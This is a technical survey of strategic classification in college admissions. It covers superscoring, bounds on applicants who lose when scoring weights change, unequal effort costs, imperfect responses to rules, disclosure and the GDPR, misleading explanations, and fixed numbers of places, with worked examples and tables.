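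Colleges commonly treat repeated attempts in one of two ways. Single-sitting uses the attempt with the best overall score, while superscoring combines the best mathematics score and the best verbal score, even if they come from different days. Both methods raise expected scores above those from a single attempt, and superscoring raises them more because a student can keep a lucky score in each subject. Under superscoring, a student who does unexpectedly well in mathematics can put all further effort into the verbal test. If the burden of preparing rises in proportion to effort, superscoring also leads students to prepare less for the first attempt.

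But superscoring can bring in able students who wouldn't otherwise take the test. If each additional bit of preparation is harder than the last, preparing for both subjects at once is especially hard, and some students with little money can manage only one at a time. Ling and colleagues proved that superscoring gives a college a better class when there are enough such students to make up for the noise it adds to everyone's scores.

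A simulation of 10,000 students used settings based on 2025 data from the College Board, which runs the SAT. Under superscoring, 95.3% of students in the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47.4% in the poorest fifth. The simulated college admitted the top 5% of applicants by score. It rejected 76.0% of the poorest students whose ability placed them in the top 5%, compared with 8.6% of the richest. The figures under single-sitting were similar, at 76.0% and 8.2%, so most of the gap seems to come from unequal costs of preparing and retaking, not from superscoring. Subtracting from each student's score the benefit expected from luck, given their number of attempts, reduced the rejection rate for able poor students to 52.0%. Adjusting scores separately for each wealth group reduced it to 16.0%.

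Retaking the test complicates the bound because the decision to retake depends on the rule. Suppose a tenth of the variance in baseline test scores is luck. The better of two attempts is then 0.178 standard deviations above a single attempt on average, with no extra study. That adds 0.071 points to an applicant's score under θ* and 0.156 under θAO. With a responsiveness of 0.25, retaking is worthwhile if its cost is below 0.018 under θ* or below 0.039 under θAO. Applicants with costs in between retake only if the college publishes θAO, so their test scores before any extra study differ between the two rules.

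Retaking also separates the averages of rich and poor applicants. Among people who would retake under either rule, about 19% lose from the switch to θAO, versus 23.2% of those who never retake. The difference is small compared with the effect of self-selection, but it consistently favors people who can afford a second attempt.

### When only the outcome responds

In other work on performative prediction, "fixed covariates" has the stronger meaning that the features people report stay the same whatever rule the institution uses. The prediction affects the outcome directly. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are at risk of not graduating and direct help to them. The prediction may change whether a pupil graduates, but it can't change the pupil's past test scores.

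In Kim and Perdomo's model, a person's features x come from a fixed population. The institution makes a prediction or decision ŷ, and the outcome then occurs with a probability p*(x, ŷ) that depends on both x and ŷ. They say that this framework doesn't capture strategic classification.

In an invented example, a pupil has an 80% chance of graduating if the district predicts failure and provides a tutor, and a 60% chance if it predicts success and does nothing. If the district wants the pupil to graduate, it should predict failure, even though that prediction has an 80% chance of being wrong. It should predict success if it wants accurate predictions, because that prediction has a 60% chance of being right. The district can use the same two probabilities to choose a prediction for either goal.

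Kim and Perdomo proved that this holds much more generally. For any set of objectives and any set of competing decision rules, there is a single model of the outcome from which an institution can derive, for each objective, a decision rule nearly as good as the best competitor. The model can be fairly simple even if the true probabilities are very complicated. An institution can learn it from data in which it assigned decisions at random, provided it can solve ordinary prediction problems with the same kinds of rule.

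In the college model, by contrast, the score affects college grades only through the covariates. If applicants could not change their covariates, λ would be zero, half of them would lose some chance of admission in the switch to θAO, and the bound on losses above 0.1 would be 34.4%. A direct effect of the score on later grades would change which weights the college prefers, but not the bound, which concerns only scores and admission. Such an effect could arise if lecturers saw the admission scores and expected more of high scorers, since students sometimes do better when teachers expect more of them.

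*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an institution can learn such direct effects from its existing records. Its example is a lender whose forecasts set interest rates and so influence defaults. The lender needs records of its forecasts, but these generally aren't enough, because if the forecast is a fixed function of the borrower's features, the lender never sees two different forecasts for the same features.

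Suppose a feature x has a direct effect of x on the outcome, the forecast adds half its own value, and the lender has always forecast 2x. The average outcome is then x + 0.5 × 2x = 2x. The records would look the same if the direct effect were 2x and the forecast had no effect. If the lender starts to forecast x instead, the average outcome will fall to 1.5x, whereas under the second explanation it would stay at 2x. The lender can't tell which explanation is right by collecting more data while still forecasting 2x.

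Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three ways out:

- **Random variation in the forecasts.** The lender can then learn what a new model would do, as long as the old one sometimes made the same forecasts for the same people. Noise added to protect privacy would serve, but lenders can't easily set interest rates at random.
- **A forecast more complicated than the direct effect.** If the lender had forecast 2x + x² and knew that the direct effect was a straight line, any curve in the outcomes would have to come from the forecast. This also requires the two effects to add up and the forecast's effect to be linear.
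- **Forecasts that fall into categories.** If borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are alike but receive different forecasts, a jump in their outcomes reveals the forecast's effect. To extend the result to borrowers far from the cutoff, the lender has to assume that the effects of features and forecasts simply add up.

In tests on American census data with simulated effects, a model that took the old forecast as an input predicted well under a new rule when one of these conditions held. When none held, adding the forecast made predictions worse. A college with a linear score and linear effects on grades is in the same position as the lender that always forecast 2x, at least until it changes its weights. After the change, students with the same covariates as earlier students receive different scores, and the college can compare the two groups' grades if nothing else that affects grades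 has changed.

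## The assumption that all applicants know the rule and respond alike

In most of the calculations so far, the effort term λ has been 0.457 points for every applicant in the college example. This requires effort to pay off equally for everyone, meaning that all applicants share the same effort conversion matrix E and the same responsiveness γ. It also requires every applicant to know the published parameters θ exactly and to choose the effort that maximises their utility.

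Each requirement settles a different part of the formula for λ. Suppose an applicant believes that the weights are w when they are really θ. The applicant makes the effort γEᵀw, but the college scores the result with its true weights, so the gain in score is

γθᵀEEᵀw.

The applicant's λ is this gain under θAO minus the gain under θ*. Equal payoff means that everyone has the same γ and E, optimising means that each applicant chooses the effort γEᵀw, and knowing the rule means that w equals θ. If a group doesn't meet one of these requirements but its members still share one λ, the bound holds for that group with its own λ. The bound for the whole population is then the average of the groups' bounds, weighted by group size.

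### Effort that pays off unequally

For some applicants, each unit of effort may raise both covariates by half as much as it does for everyone else, perhaps because they have nowhere quiet to study. Their λ would be a quarter of the usual value, because the lower returns also lead them to make half as much effort. The table shows this group and four others, with the college choosing between the same two rules as before.

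| Group | λ | Lose anything | Bound on losses above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original applicants | 0.457 | 23.2% | 12.9% |
| half the responsiveness | 0.229 | 35.7% | 22.1% |
| half the conversion of all effort | 0.114 | 42.7% | 28.0% |
| half the conversion of test preparation only | 0.008 | 49.5% | 34.0% |
| a quarter of the conversion of test preparation only | −0.105 | 56.7% | 40.8% |

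Applicants who are worse off only in test preparation lose more often than those who are worse off in everything. Moving to θAO shifts weight onto the test, where these applicants are less able to raise their scores. In the last row, λ is negative even though selection and improvement align for the college as a whole. Alignment rules out a negative λ only for applicants whose E is the one the college used to compute θAO.

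If half of the applicants had the original conversion and half had the halved one, 33.0% of the whole pool would lose something, but applicants with the halved conversion would be almost twice as likely to lose as the others. Disadvantages can also add up. In a group with halved conversion whose test scores already lag behind its grades, with an average baseline of (−0.5, 0.5), 69.9% would lose.

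Vo and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal payoff may overlook important differences between individuals. In an appendix, they add random variation to each simulated applicant's E, including variation that depends on whether the applicant is from an advantaged background. As the variation grows, their optimal weights and estimates of θ* get worse, but remain no worse than the alternatives. They did not run the same test on the bound, although the table suggests that the assumption matters a great deal there.

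In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied how unequal costs of changing features affect an institution's mistakes. In their model, one published cutoff applies to two groups, and the same change in features costs members of group B more than members of group A. People will bear a cost of up to 1 to be accepted, and changing their features never makes them more qualified.

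Suppose that people in both groups are qualified if they start with a score of at least 0.5, and that raising a score by 0.1 costs a member of A 0.4 and a member of B 1. Members of A will then raise their scores by at most 0.25, and members of B by at most 0.1. A cutoff of 0.75 would admit exactly the qualified members of A, and a cutoff of 0.6 would do the same for B. A cutoff of 0.7 admits unqualified members of A who start between 0.45 and 0.5, and it rejects qualified members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.6. Hu and colleagues proved that any cutoff worth considering wrongly admits only members of A and wrongly rejects only members of B, and that the same is true with several features if costs are linear.

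In the college example, part of the advantage is real, because effort also raises college grades. Compare two applicants with the same baseline, one with the original conversion and one with half of it. Under θ*, the first applicant's score and college grade are both 0.272 points higher. Under θAO, the gap grows to 0.615 points in scores but only to 0.344 in college grades, so the college overstates the difference between them by 0.271 points. If both have average baselines, the gap in their admission chances roughly doubles, from 0.105 to 0.213.

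### Costs that change with the rule

An institution could try to help by paying some of the disadvantaged group's costs. Hu and colleagues give an example in which this makes both groups worse off. The institution pays 44% of the costs of B, the disadvantaged group. This reduces the difference between the groups, and the institution then raises its cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546. A member of B who starts at 0.38 used to pay 0.18 to reach the cutoff and now pays 0.82, even after the subsidy. Some qualified members of B no longer get in. Members of A face the higher cutoff without any subsidy. The institution benefits because it makes fewer mistakes.

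The higher cutoff causes the harm, and Hu and colleagues point out that an institution can prevent it by leaving its standard unchanged when it pays the subsidy. The kind of effort subsidized may matter too. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers a subsidy for recourse, meaning the changes that an institution recommends to people it has turned down. This subsidy lowers the cost of recourse but not of manipulation. As it grows, the social cost to each group falls towards zero, and so does the gap between them. A college that wanted to help poorer applicants would therefore do better to pay for coursework tuition than for lessons in guessing, and to promise not to raise its standard in return.

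Costs can also change unintentionally. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, cite American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their model, a college picks this year's rule knowing that it will affect next year's costs, but not exactly how. In their experiments, a college that takes this into account makes somewhat worse decisions in the first year but does better over the two years combined, partly because its first rule makes later manipulation more expensive.

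The formula for λ uses the same E for both rules. Suppose instead that publishing θAO creates a rush for test tutors, so that a unit of effort or money raises the test score by 1.5 standard deviations rather than 2. Under θ* there is no rush, and the figure stays at 2. Then λ falls from 0.457 to 0.125, and the share of applicants who lose from the switch rises from 23.2% to 42.1%. Publishing θAO could also have the opposite effect on E if tutors became more skilled or free practice material became common. A college that measured E under its old rule would not know how large the change would be or whether E would rise or fall.

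### Applicants who do not respond optimally

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that people don't respond perfectly even to a rule they can see. If everyone responded perfectly to an institution that accepts all applicants above a cutoff, each applicant would either move exactly to the cutoff or stay where they are. The distribution of scores would then have a spike at the cutoff and an empty stretch just below it.

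Real scores often show no jump at the cutoff. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best loans, but scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although an extra half star brings in customers. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but only because teachers adjusted them while grading. After reforms in 2012 largely prevented that, the jumps disappeared.

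This evidence counts against models in which people aim for a cutoff, such as those of Hu and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues. It is less of a problem for the linear model, in which all applicants shift smoothly. The evidence doesn't show why the spike is missing. People may misjudge the rule, or they may understand it but have little control over their scores.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ + ξ, where ξ is random and averages zero. Some results that fail under perfect response hold in this model. Under perfect response, if even a small share of people chosen at random ignore the rule, there may be no stable rule for an institution to reach by refitting. An institution that assumes perfect response also plans for the worst case, so it sets a stricter cutoff than it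 would for noisy responders, and qualified people have to do more to get in.

In the college example, random errors make little difference. Overrating the test raises an applicant's score by as much as underrating it by the same amount lowers it, so the errors spread out the changes in score but leave the average λ unchanged. If applicants' errors about each weight have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated between the two rules, the share who lose from the switch rises from 23.2% to 25.4%.

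Errors matter more when they all point in one direction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports such errors in an online study of 100 Americans. Participants advised a family member on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application. A bar chart showed them the true weight of each part. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

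| Rule shown | Participants | Found a best plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With two features of unequal weight, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. On average, participants spent 2.13 hours too few on the résumé. With four features of unequal weight, they spent 4.11 hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important one, on which the best plan spent no time. When features had the same weight, participants who divided their time incorrectly spent too much on the one with the lower starting score.

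Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to a tendency to see unequal weights as more equal than they are. As they partly recognise, the study can't fully separate this from other explanations. Someone might read the chart correctly but dislike leaving any part of the application untouched, or might miscalculate the diminishing returns. The task was also hypothetical and took about five minutes. Applicants with months to prepare and a real place at stake may do better, although Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which some borrowers changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

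Suppose that applicants to the college misread each weight as halfway between its true value and the average of the two. They take θ* to be (0.525, 0.775) and θAO to be (0.776, 0.586). Under θ* they work harder on the test than they should, and since test scores are easy to raise, they gain 0.384 points instead of 0.363, but with more effort. Under θAO they neglect the test and gain 0.748 instead of 0.820. The difference between the two gains, λ, is 0.364, and 28.0% of applicants lose from the switch. So publishing the weights doesn't guarantee the λ in the bound, even if every applicant reads them.

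Mistakes of this kind have more varied effects when there is a cutoff. Some people stop short because they think they have already done enough, some do more than they need to, and some give up on a cutoff they could have reached. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can be worse off when people are bad at gaming its rule, because the people who fall short may be mostly qualified. In one of their examples, the institution is worse off even though it knows about the mistakes and adjusts its rule for them.

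Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a model of applicants from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Their applicants differ from perfect responders in three ways:

- **Loss aversion.** They count the cost of effort more heavily than an equal benefit, so they sometimes give up on changes that would have been worthwhile.
- **Reference points.** They judge results against their own expectations. Someone just below the standard makes a small adjustment, while someone far below it doesn't try.
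- **Distorted probabilities.** They overrate small chances, and so misjudge how much they need to change.

An institution that expects perfect responses can set its cutoff too high or too low. If it raises the cutoff to offset manipulation that never happens, it rejects qualified people who didn't manipulate anything. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. In under-defence, people manipulate more than the institution expected, and unqualified ones get past the cutoff.

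Loss aversion is easy to add to the college example. If applicants give the burden of effort twice as much weight, they make half as much effort, λ falls to 0.229, and 35.7% lose from the switch, just as if their responsiveness were halved. Reference points are a bigger problem for the proof. If effort depends on how far an applicant starts from the standard, λ depends on the baseline, and the last step of the proof fails because it treats λ as a constant. The college would have to calculate λ separately for each baseline and then count how many applicants lose.

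### Applicants who know only part of the rule

If an institution keeps its rule secret, people have to infer it from what happened to others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022) in which people see the features and scores of some earlier applicants. Members of different groups see different applicants, and may, for example, see only the results of people like themselves. Groups then respond differently to the same rule, and this alone can produce unfair results.

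The college example shows how large the effect can be. If a school's past applicants all had about the same test score, its pupils can see that better grades led to better results, but they cannot tell how much the test counts. They might judge the weight on grades correctly and assume that the test has no weight. If the college secretly uses θAO, these pupils gain 0.060 points from their effort, while applicants who know the rule gain 0.820. With an average baseline, a pupil from this school has an admission chance of 0.524, compared with 0.794 for an applicant who knows the rule.

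For the pupils of this school, λ is −0.142, so 59.0% of them lose if the college secretly moves from θ* to θAO. Publishing the weights removes the difference completely if all applicants read and understand them. This seems a stronger argument for publication than the points every applicant gains from it, because those gains can't raise everyone's chance of admission when the number of places is fixed.

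Ghalme and colleagues, who defined the price of opacity, compared complete secrecy with complete openness. Cohen and colleagues study partial disclosure. In their model, people start with shared beliefs about which rule the institution might be using. The institution may rule out some possibilities but may not lie, so the true rule must be among those that remain. For example, a software company might tell candidates that it will ask about lists and binary trees without giving them the questions. People then choose their features by weighing their chance of acceptance against the effort and expense of changing them.

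Revealing part of a decision rule can be better for the institution than revealing all of it or none. In an invented example, suppose an interview will cover one of four equally likely topics, and a candidate passes only if they prepared that topic. Passing is worth 1 to a candidate. On the same scale, the effort of preparing a topic is 0.3 for a qualified candidate and 0.7 for an unqualified one.

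- If the company says nothing, each topic prepared adds a quarter to the chance of passing. This isn't worth 0.3, so nobody prepares and nobody passes.
- If it names the topic, everybody prepares it and everybody passes.
- If it narrows the list to two topics, each one adds a half to the chance of passing. Qualified candidates prepare both and pass, while unqualified candidates don't find it worthwhile.

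An institution that chooses well never does worse with partial release than with full release, since full release is one of its options. But Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best release is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, even if each person's qualification is a single number. They found efficient solutions when people consider all possible rules equally likely.

Their institution wants only to sort people accurately, and it treats preparation as potentially misleading. A college that wants applicants to learn has another reason to publish its rule, because applicants who don't know that coursework counts will do less of it.

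### What the law requires

European data-protection law requires an explanation, but not necessarily disclosure of the rule itself. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a customer could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The European Union's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that this right entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

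Handing over a complicated formula doesn't meet this standard. Telling the person how much different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The right covers only individuals who ask about their own case, so it doesn't require a lender to publish its weights to everyone in advance. For credit scoring in Europe, it is therefore realistic to assume that an applicant has an explanation. The bound's assumption that applicants are fully informed is realistic mainly where an institution chooses to publish a simple rule or another law requires it to.

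### Explanations that mislead

Vo, Chau and colleagues give a car insurance example of an explanation that leads to a harmful response, one that leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. An insurer predicts a customer's risk as x², where x is some feature of the customer. The customer has x = 5, so their risk is 25, and they want to lower it. The insurer does not reveal the formula, but gives the customer a straight-line approximation, 10x − 25, that is accurate near x = 5.

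Lowering x costs the customer 9 per unit for the first three units and more after that. On the straight line, each unit lowers the predicted risk by 10, so the customer lowers x by three units, expecting to gain 30 at a cost of 27. But the true risk falls only from 25 to 4, a gain of 21, so the customer ends up 6 worse off. A customer who knew the true formula would have lowered x by only half a unit and come out slightly ahead.

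In symbols, if g is the true rule, x₀ the person's original features and u(g, x) the person's utility from having the features x, then a response x is non-harmful when

u(g, x) ≥ u(g, x₀).

The condition that a simplified rule f must not overstate gains can be written in the same way. Where lower scores are better, as with insurance, it is

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every x that would truly lower the score. To see why a safe rule has to meet it, suppose that f promises a gain of 30 from some change and the true gain is 21. Someone for whom this change costs 27, and every other change costs far more, will make it and regret it. The same argument rules out promising any gain from a change that doesn't help at all.

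Common explanation methods are not designed to meet this condition. In a simulation with 100 people and a curved scoring rule, an approximation similar to the insurer's, but with a curve instead of a line, led 49% of people to make themselves worse off. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around each person's case, led 95% to do so. These percentages depend on the rule and the costs in the simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often real explanations cause harm. But the simulation shows that an explanation can be roughly accurate near a person's current features and still mislead them about which changes to make.

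### Recommendations in place of explanations

Nobody in the same simulation was worse off when the institution instead recommended one specific change and stated the resulting score. The researchers generated these recommendations at random, but people declined the bad ones.

Recommendations can also replace any other safe explanation. If an explanation would lead a person to a non-harmful response, the institution can recommend that response directly, and the person will accept it. But the institution has to know what to recommend. Three people with identical features but different costs might respond to a simplified rule in three different ways, while a single recommendation can produce only two responses, accepting and declining. The result therefore extends to whole methods of explanation only if people with the same features who receive the same explanation respond alike. An institution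 could come closer to meeting this condition by first asking people about their circumstances. For instance, an insurer could ask whether a customer would rather take a driving course or install a tracking device.

An institution can also design its recommendations to serve its own purposes. Vo, Chau and colleagues trained a scoring rule together with its recommendations, using a German credit dataset with simulated responses. The rule achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for rules with standard recommendations. About 84% of the simulated applicants followed the jointly trained recommendations, whereas all of them followed the standard ones.

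Being non-harmful is a low standard, however. In the college example, an applicant who knows that the rule is θAO puts 0.436 units of effort into the test and 0.123 into grades, and the burden of this effort offsets half of the benefit. Suppose that the college instead keeps its weights secret and recommends the test score and grades that would result from exactly twice this effort. The benefit doubles but the burden quadruples, so the applicant ends up exactly as well off as by doing nothing. Vo, Chau and colleagues assume that people accept a recommendation in the case of a tie, and the college could make it slightly less demanding to be sure.

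The college would get twice the improvement in college grades, 0.918 points instead of 0.459, and its applicants would get none of the benefit they value. No applicant would have made a harmful response, and each would have received an accurate statement of how a change in their data would affect their score. Applicants would need to know the weights to see that they would have been better off stopping halfway.

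## Monotone admission rates, limited places and competing institutions

The bound makes assumptions about the college as well as about its applicants. Vo and colleagues place three conditions on the admission function, δ:

- δ is the same function whichever rule the college publishes, so ξ(θ*) = δ(ŷ(θ*)) and ξ(θAO) = δ(ŷ(θAO)).
- δ is increasing.
- δ is Lipschitz continuous, so some finite L limits its steepness.

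Most institutions that use scores prefer higher ones, so the requirement that δ be increasing is easy to meet, though an employer that turned away overqualified candidates would violate it. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because a sharp cut-off violates Lipschitz continuity and a fixed number of places means that δ can't stay the same.

### A sharp cut-off

If a college admits only applicants who score at least 0.5, an applicant whose score slips from 0.501 to 0.499 goes from certain admission to certain rejection. No finite L can account for this jump. If the cut-off stays fixed, the only part of the bound that still holds is the 23.2% share of applicants whose scores drop when θ* is replaced by θAO.

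Luck makes the condition more plausible. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) models students who choose how much to study but can't fully control their marks. Suppose an applicant's final score is the score they prepared for plus normally distributed luck with standard deviation s. Their chance of clearing a sharp cut-off then varies smoothly with the score they prepared for, with a maximum slope of 0.399/s.

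The admission function Φ(ŷ) in the college example can describe a sharp cut-off at 0 on a test score that includes some luck, with a standard deviation of one point. For the steeper function Φ(10ŷ), the standard deviation is a tenth of a point. So a college with a sharp cut-off can still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the more reliable its test is, the weaker the bound.

### A fixed number of places

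The average score in the college example is 0.363 under θ* and 0.820 under θAO. A college that wants to admit half of its applicants under θ* sets its cut-off at 0.363. If it kept that cut-off after switching to θAO, it would admit 67.6% of applicants. If it has no room for the extra students, it has to raise the cut-off by 0.457 points, the same amount every applicant gained through effort.

With the old cut-off, 3.4% of applicants would lose their places and 21.0% would gain one. With a fixed number of places, 10.2% would lose a place and the same share would gain one. That share depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 36.7 degrees, or 10.2% of a full turn. Those who lose a place are a fifth of the applicants the college would have admitted. If the college admitted only the top 5% of applicants, switching weights would replace about half of those admitted.

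Vo and colleagues define a smoother rule of this kind, called ranking selection, in which an applicant's chance of admission equals the share of applicants who score no higher. For an applicant with baseline b, this is

P( (B + Ea)·θ ≤ (b + Ea)·θ ) = P( B·θ ≤ b·θ ).

The effort Ea is the same for everyone, so it cancels. If baselines are independent and normal, the chance is Φ(b·θ/(σ‖θ‖)), which depends only on the baseline and the direction of the weights. The table shows the applicant with baseline (−1, 1) under four ways of allocating places.

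| How the college admits | Chance under θ* | Chance under θAO | Share of all applicants who lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed function Φ(ŷ) | 0.806 | 0.669 | 23.2% |
| same curve, shifted to keep the number admitted constant | 0.806 | 0.494 | 49.8% |
| ranking selection | 0.694 | 0.351 | 50% |
| top half admitted | 1 | 0 | 10.2% |

The bound fails under ranking selection. It limits the share of applicants who lose more than 0.1 to 12.9%, but numerical integration gives about 27%. Vo and colleagues introduce ranking selection only as a way to estimate the causal parameters, and don't claim that the bound covers it. Still, the bound wouldn't cover a college while it used ranking selection for that purpose. It also doesn't cover the college in their simulations, which admits the top half of its applicants.

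The proof is easy to adapt. If the admission function keeps its shape but the cut-off rises by κ points, an applicant's score has to rise by κ just to keep the same chance, so λ − κ replaces λ:

P(loss > M) ≤ Φ( −(M/L + λ − κ) / (σ‖θAO − θ*‖) ).

In the second row of the table, κ is 0.454, which cancels almost all of λ. The bound on losses above 0.1 rises to 34.2%. For ranking selection with independent normal baselines, the corresponding bound is Φ(−M/(L‖u − v‖)), where u and v are the two sets of weights scaled to length 1 and L is 0.399. This bound is 34.5%, and the true figure is about 27%.

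Limited places also weaken the case for publication. If all applicants respond alike, publishing a rule that the college already used in secret changes nobody's position in the ranking, so the same people get in. Each applicant spends 0.103 on effort under θAO, which raises college grades but doesn't help them win a place.

### Effort when reward depends on rank

Applicants in the linear model make this effort because they value points. If they valued only places, they would work hard only when it could change their rank. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models such applicants. Each has a skill level and chooses how much effort to make, and their score is their skill multiplied by a function of effort with diminishing returns. The school sets a chance of admission for each rank, subject to a fixed number of places. Applicants maximise their chance of admission minus a penalty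 for effort, taking everyone else's effort into account.

In equilibrium, every applicant has the same chance of admission as if the school had ranked people by skill alone. Effort is equally burdensome for all applicants, and a more skilled applicant needs less of it to reach any score that a less skilled one finds worth reaching. Liu and colleagues compare the amount of effort to the price in a second-price auction, where the winner pays only what the runner-up bid. Applicants work just hard enough that nobody in the band below would gain by overtaking them.

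In their example, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the score is skill times the square root of effort, the cost is effort squared, and a place is worth 1. Suppose the school admits the top fifth, so the marginal applicant has a skill of 1.6. Someone just below that level would be willing to make one unit of effort, which costs as much as a place is worth, and would score 1.6. Everyone who gets in must therefore score 1.6. This costs the most skilled applicant 0.41 and the marginal one the full value of the place. The average cost for those admitted is 65% of the value of a place, while the other four fifths make no effort.

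Suppose the school instead admits two fifths of the top half by lottery, which fills the same number of places.

| | Top fifth admitted | Lottery among the top half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| average score of those admitted | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| average score of all applicants | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| average applicant's benefit after costs | 0.070 | 0.142 |

The lottery doubles the applicants' net benefit because a 40% chance isn't worth as much effort as a certain place. It halves the average score of the students the school admits but raises the average score of the whole population, since more people have something to compete for. Liu and colleagues proved that, among rules with a single cut-off, the school always does best without a lottery and applicants do best with more randomness. A school that can use two cut-offs may gain from some randomness if a few applicants are far more skilled than the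 rest, because it can then make those few compete with one another for the best odds.

The ranking model removes the odd result that applicants hardly respond to tiny weights, but changing the weights' direction can still reorder applicants. Liu and colleagues show that effort doesn't reorder applicants who compete on a given score. Switching from θ* to θAO changes what the score measures, and so changes how applicants rank before they make any effort.

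Effort also doesn't lead to equal ranks for people with equal talent but unequal circumstances. Liu and colleagues extend the model to two groups with the same spread of skill, where one group's surroundings multiply its scores by a smaller factor. Suppose the groups are the same size and the factors are 1 and 0.8. If the school admits the top fifth, 28.9% of the advantaged group and 11.1% of the disadvantaged group get in. With the lottery among the top half, the shares are 22.2% and 17.8%. The lottery narrows the gap by making ranks matter less. A school that could see applicants' circumstances could correct for them directly and lose less information about skill.

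### Cut-offs that applicants move

Sahoo and Wager object that Liu and colleagues' basic model gives everyone the same ability to improve their score, although richer students can more easily pay for tutoring. When this ability varies, applicants' efforts no longer cancel out in the ranking.

In the college example, suppose that half of the applicants have the original effort conversion matrix and the rest get only half as much from every kind of effort. The college admits the top half of the combined pool. It admits 44.5% of the group with lower returns under θ* and 37.9% under θAO. Members of this group earn more points under θAO than under θ*, but the other applicants gain more, which raises the cut-off. With a fixed number of places, a positive λ is not enough to protect a group's admission rate, which depends on how its λ compares with everyone else's.

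In Sahoo and Wager's model, a college keeps the same weights every year and sets the cut-off so that a fixed share of applicants gets in. Applicants differ in their starting marks and in how hard they find it to change them. They respond to the weights and last year's cut-off. The cut-off is in equilibrium if applicants' responses to it lead to the same cut-off the next year.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how much luck matters. Let α be the slowest rate, across applicants, at which the marginal cost of a higher score rises. Sahoo and Wager proved that, under some technical conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium if the variance of luck is greater than 0.242/α. If the variance is more than twice that, the cut-off converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. If the variance is below 0.242/α, there may be no equilibrium.

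Suppose every applicant would score 3 without effort, a place is worth 1, the effort of raising a score by d points reduces the applicant's payoff by 0.1d², and the college admits 30%. If luck in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the cut-off cycles through 3.3, 4.3, 5.2 and 5.9 over four years. Applicants prepare for a score somewhat above last year's cut-off, to be safe, which pushes this year's cut-off up. Once it reaches 5.9, a place is no longer worth the effort, so the next year everyone gives up and the cut-off falls back to 3.3. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, applicants respond more cautiously and the cut-off settles at 4.9.

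In the first of these cases, an applicant's chance depends on the year as well as the rule, so the result of comparing ξ(θ*) with ξ(θAO) can vary by year. In the second, each rule has its own equilibrium cut-off, and κ in the adapted bound is the difference between the two cut-offs.

A college that ignores this movement can choose worse weights. Sahoo and Wager tested three ways of choosing weights, using data on 14,915 American students from a survey that began in 1988. They simulated the students' responses, with places for 30% of students. They assumed that all students could easily raise their test scores and that richer students could raise their grades more easily than poorer ones. The table gives the average results for three possible goals, each on its own scale, with rejected students counted as zero.

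| How the college chooses its weights | Months enrolled | Academic ability | Priority to poorer students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignores applicants' responses | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.63 |
| allows for responses but not the moving cut-off | 5.10 | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| allows for both | 5.95 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Allowing for the moving cut-off helped with every goal, though only slightly with academic ability. The weights that maximised months enrolled favoured rich students, who tend to stay enrolled longer, by rewarding the grades they could raise most easily. The weights that most helped poorer students included a negative weight on grades. So the choice of goal mattered at least as much to applicants as the sophistication of the method. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because Sahoo and Wager reduced the students to eight representative types and assumed how hard it was for each type to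 improve their applications.

### Why limited places make admissions hard to predict

An applicant's chance can change even if the rule, the applicant's own marks and everyone's way of responding all stay the same, because different people apply each year. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, measure how sensitive a school's decisions are to this. They describe a school by the set of people it would choose from any given pool, and define two quantities:

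- Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one new person applies.
- Variability, for schools where only one decision can change, is the number of different admitted applicants whom a newcomer might displace, depending on who the newcomer is.

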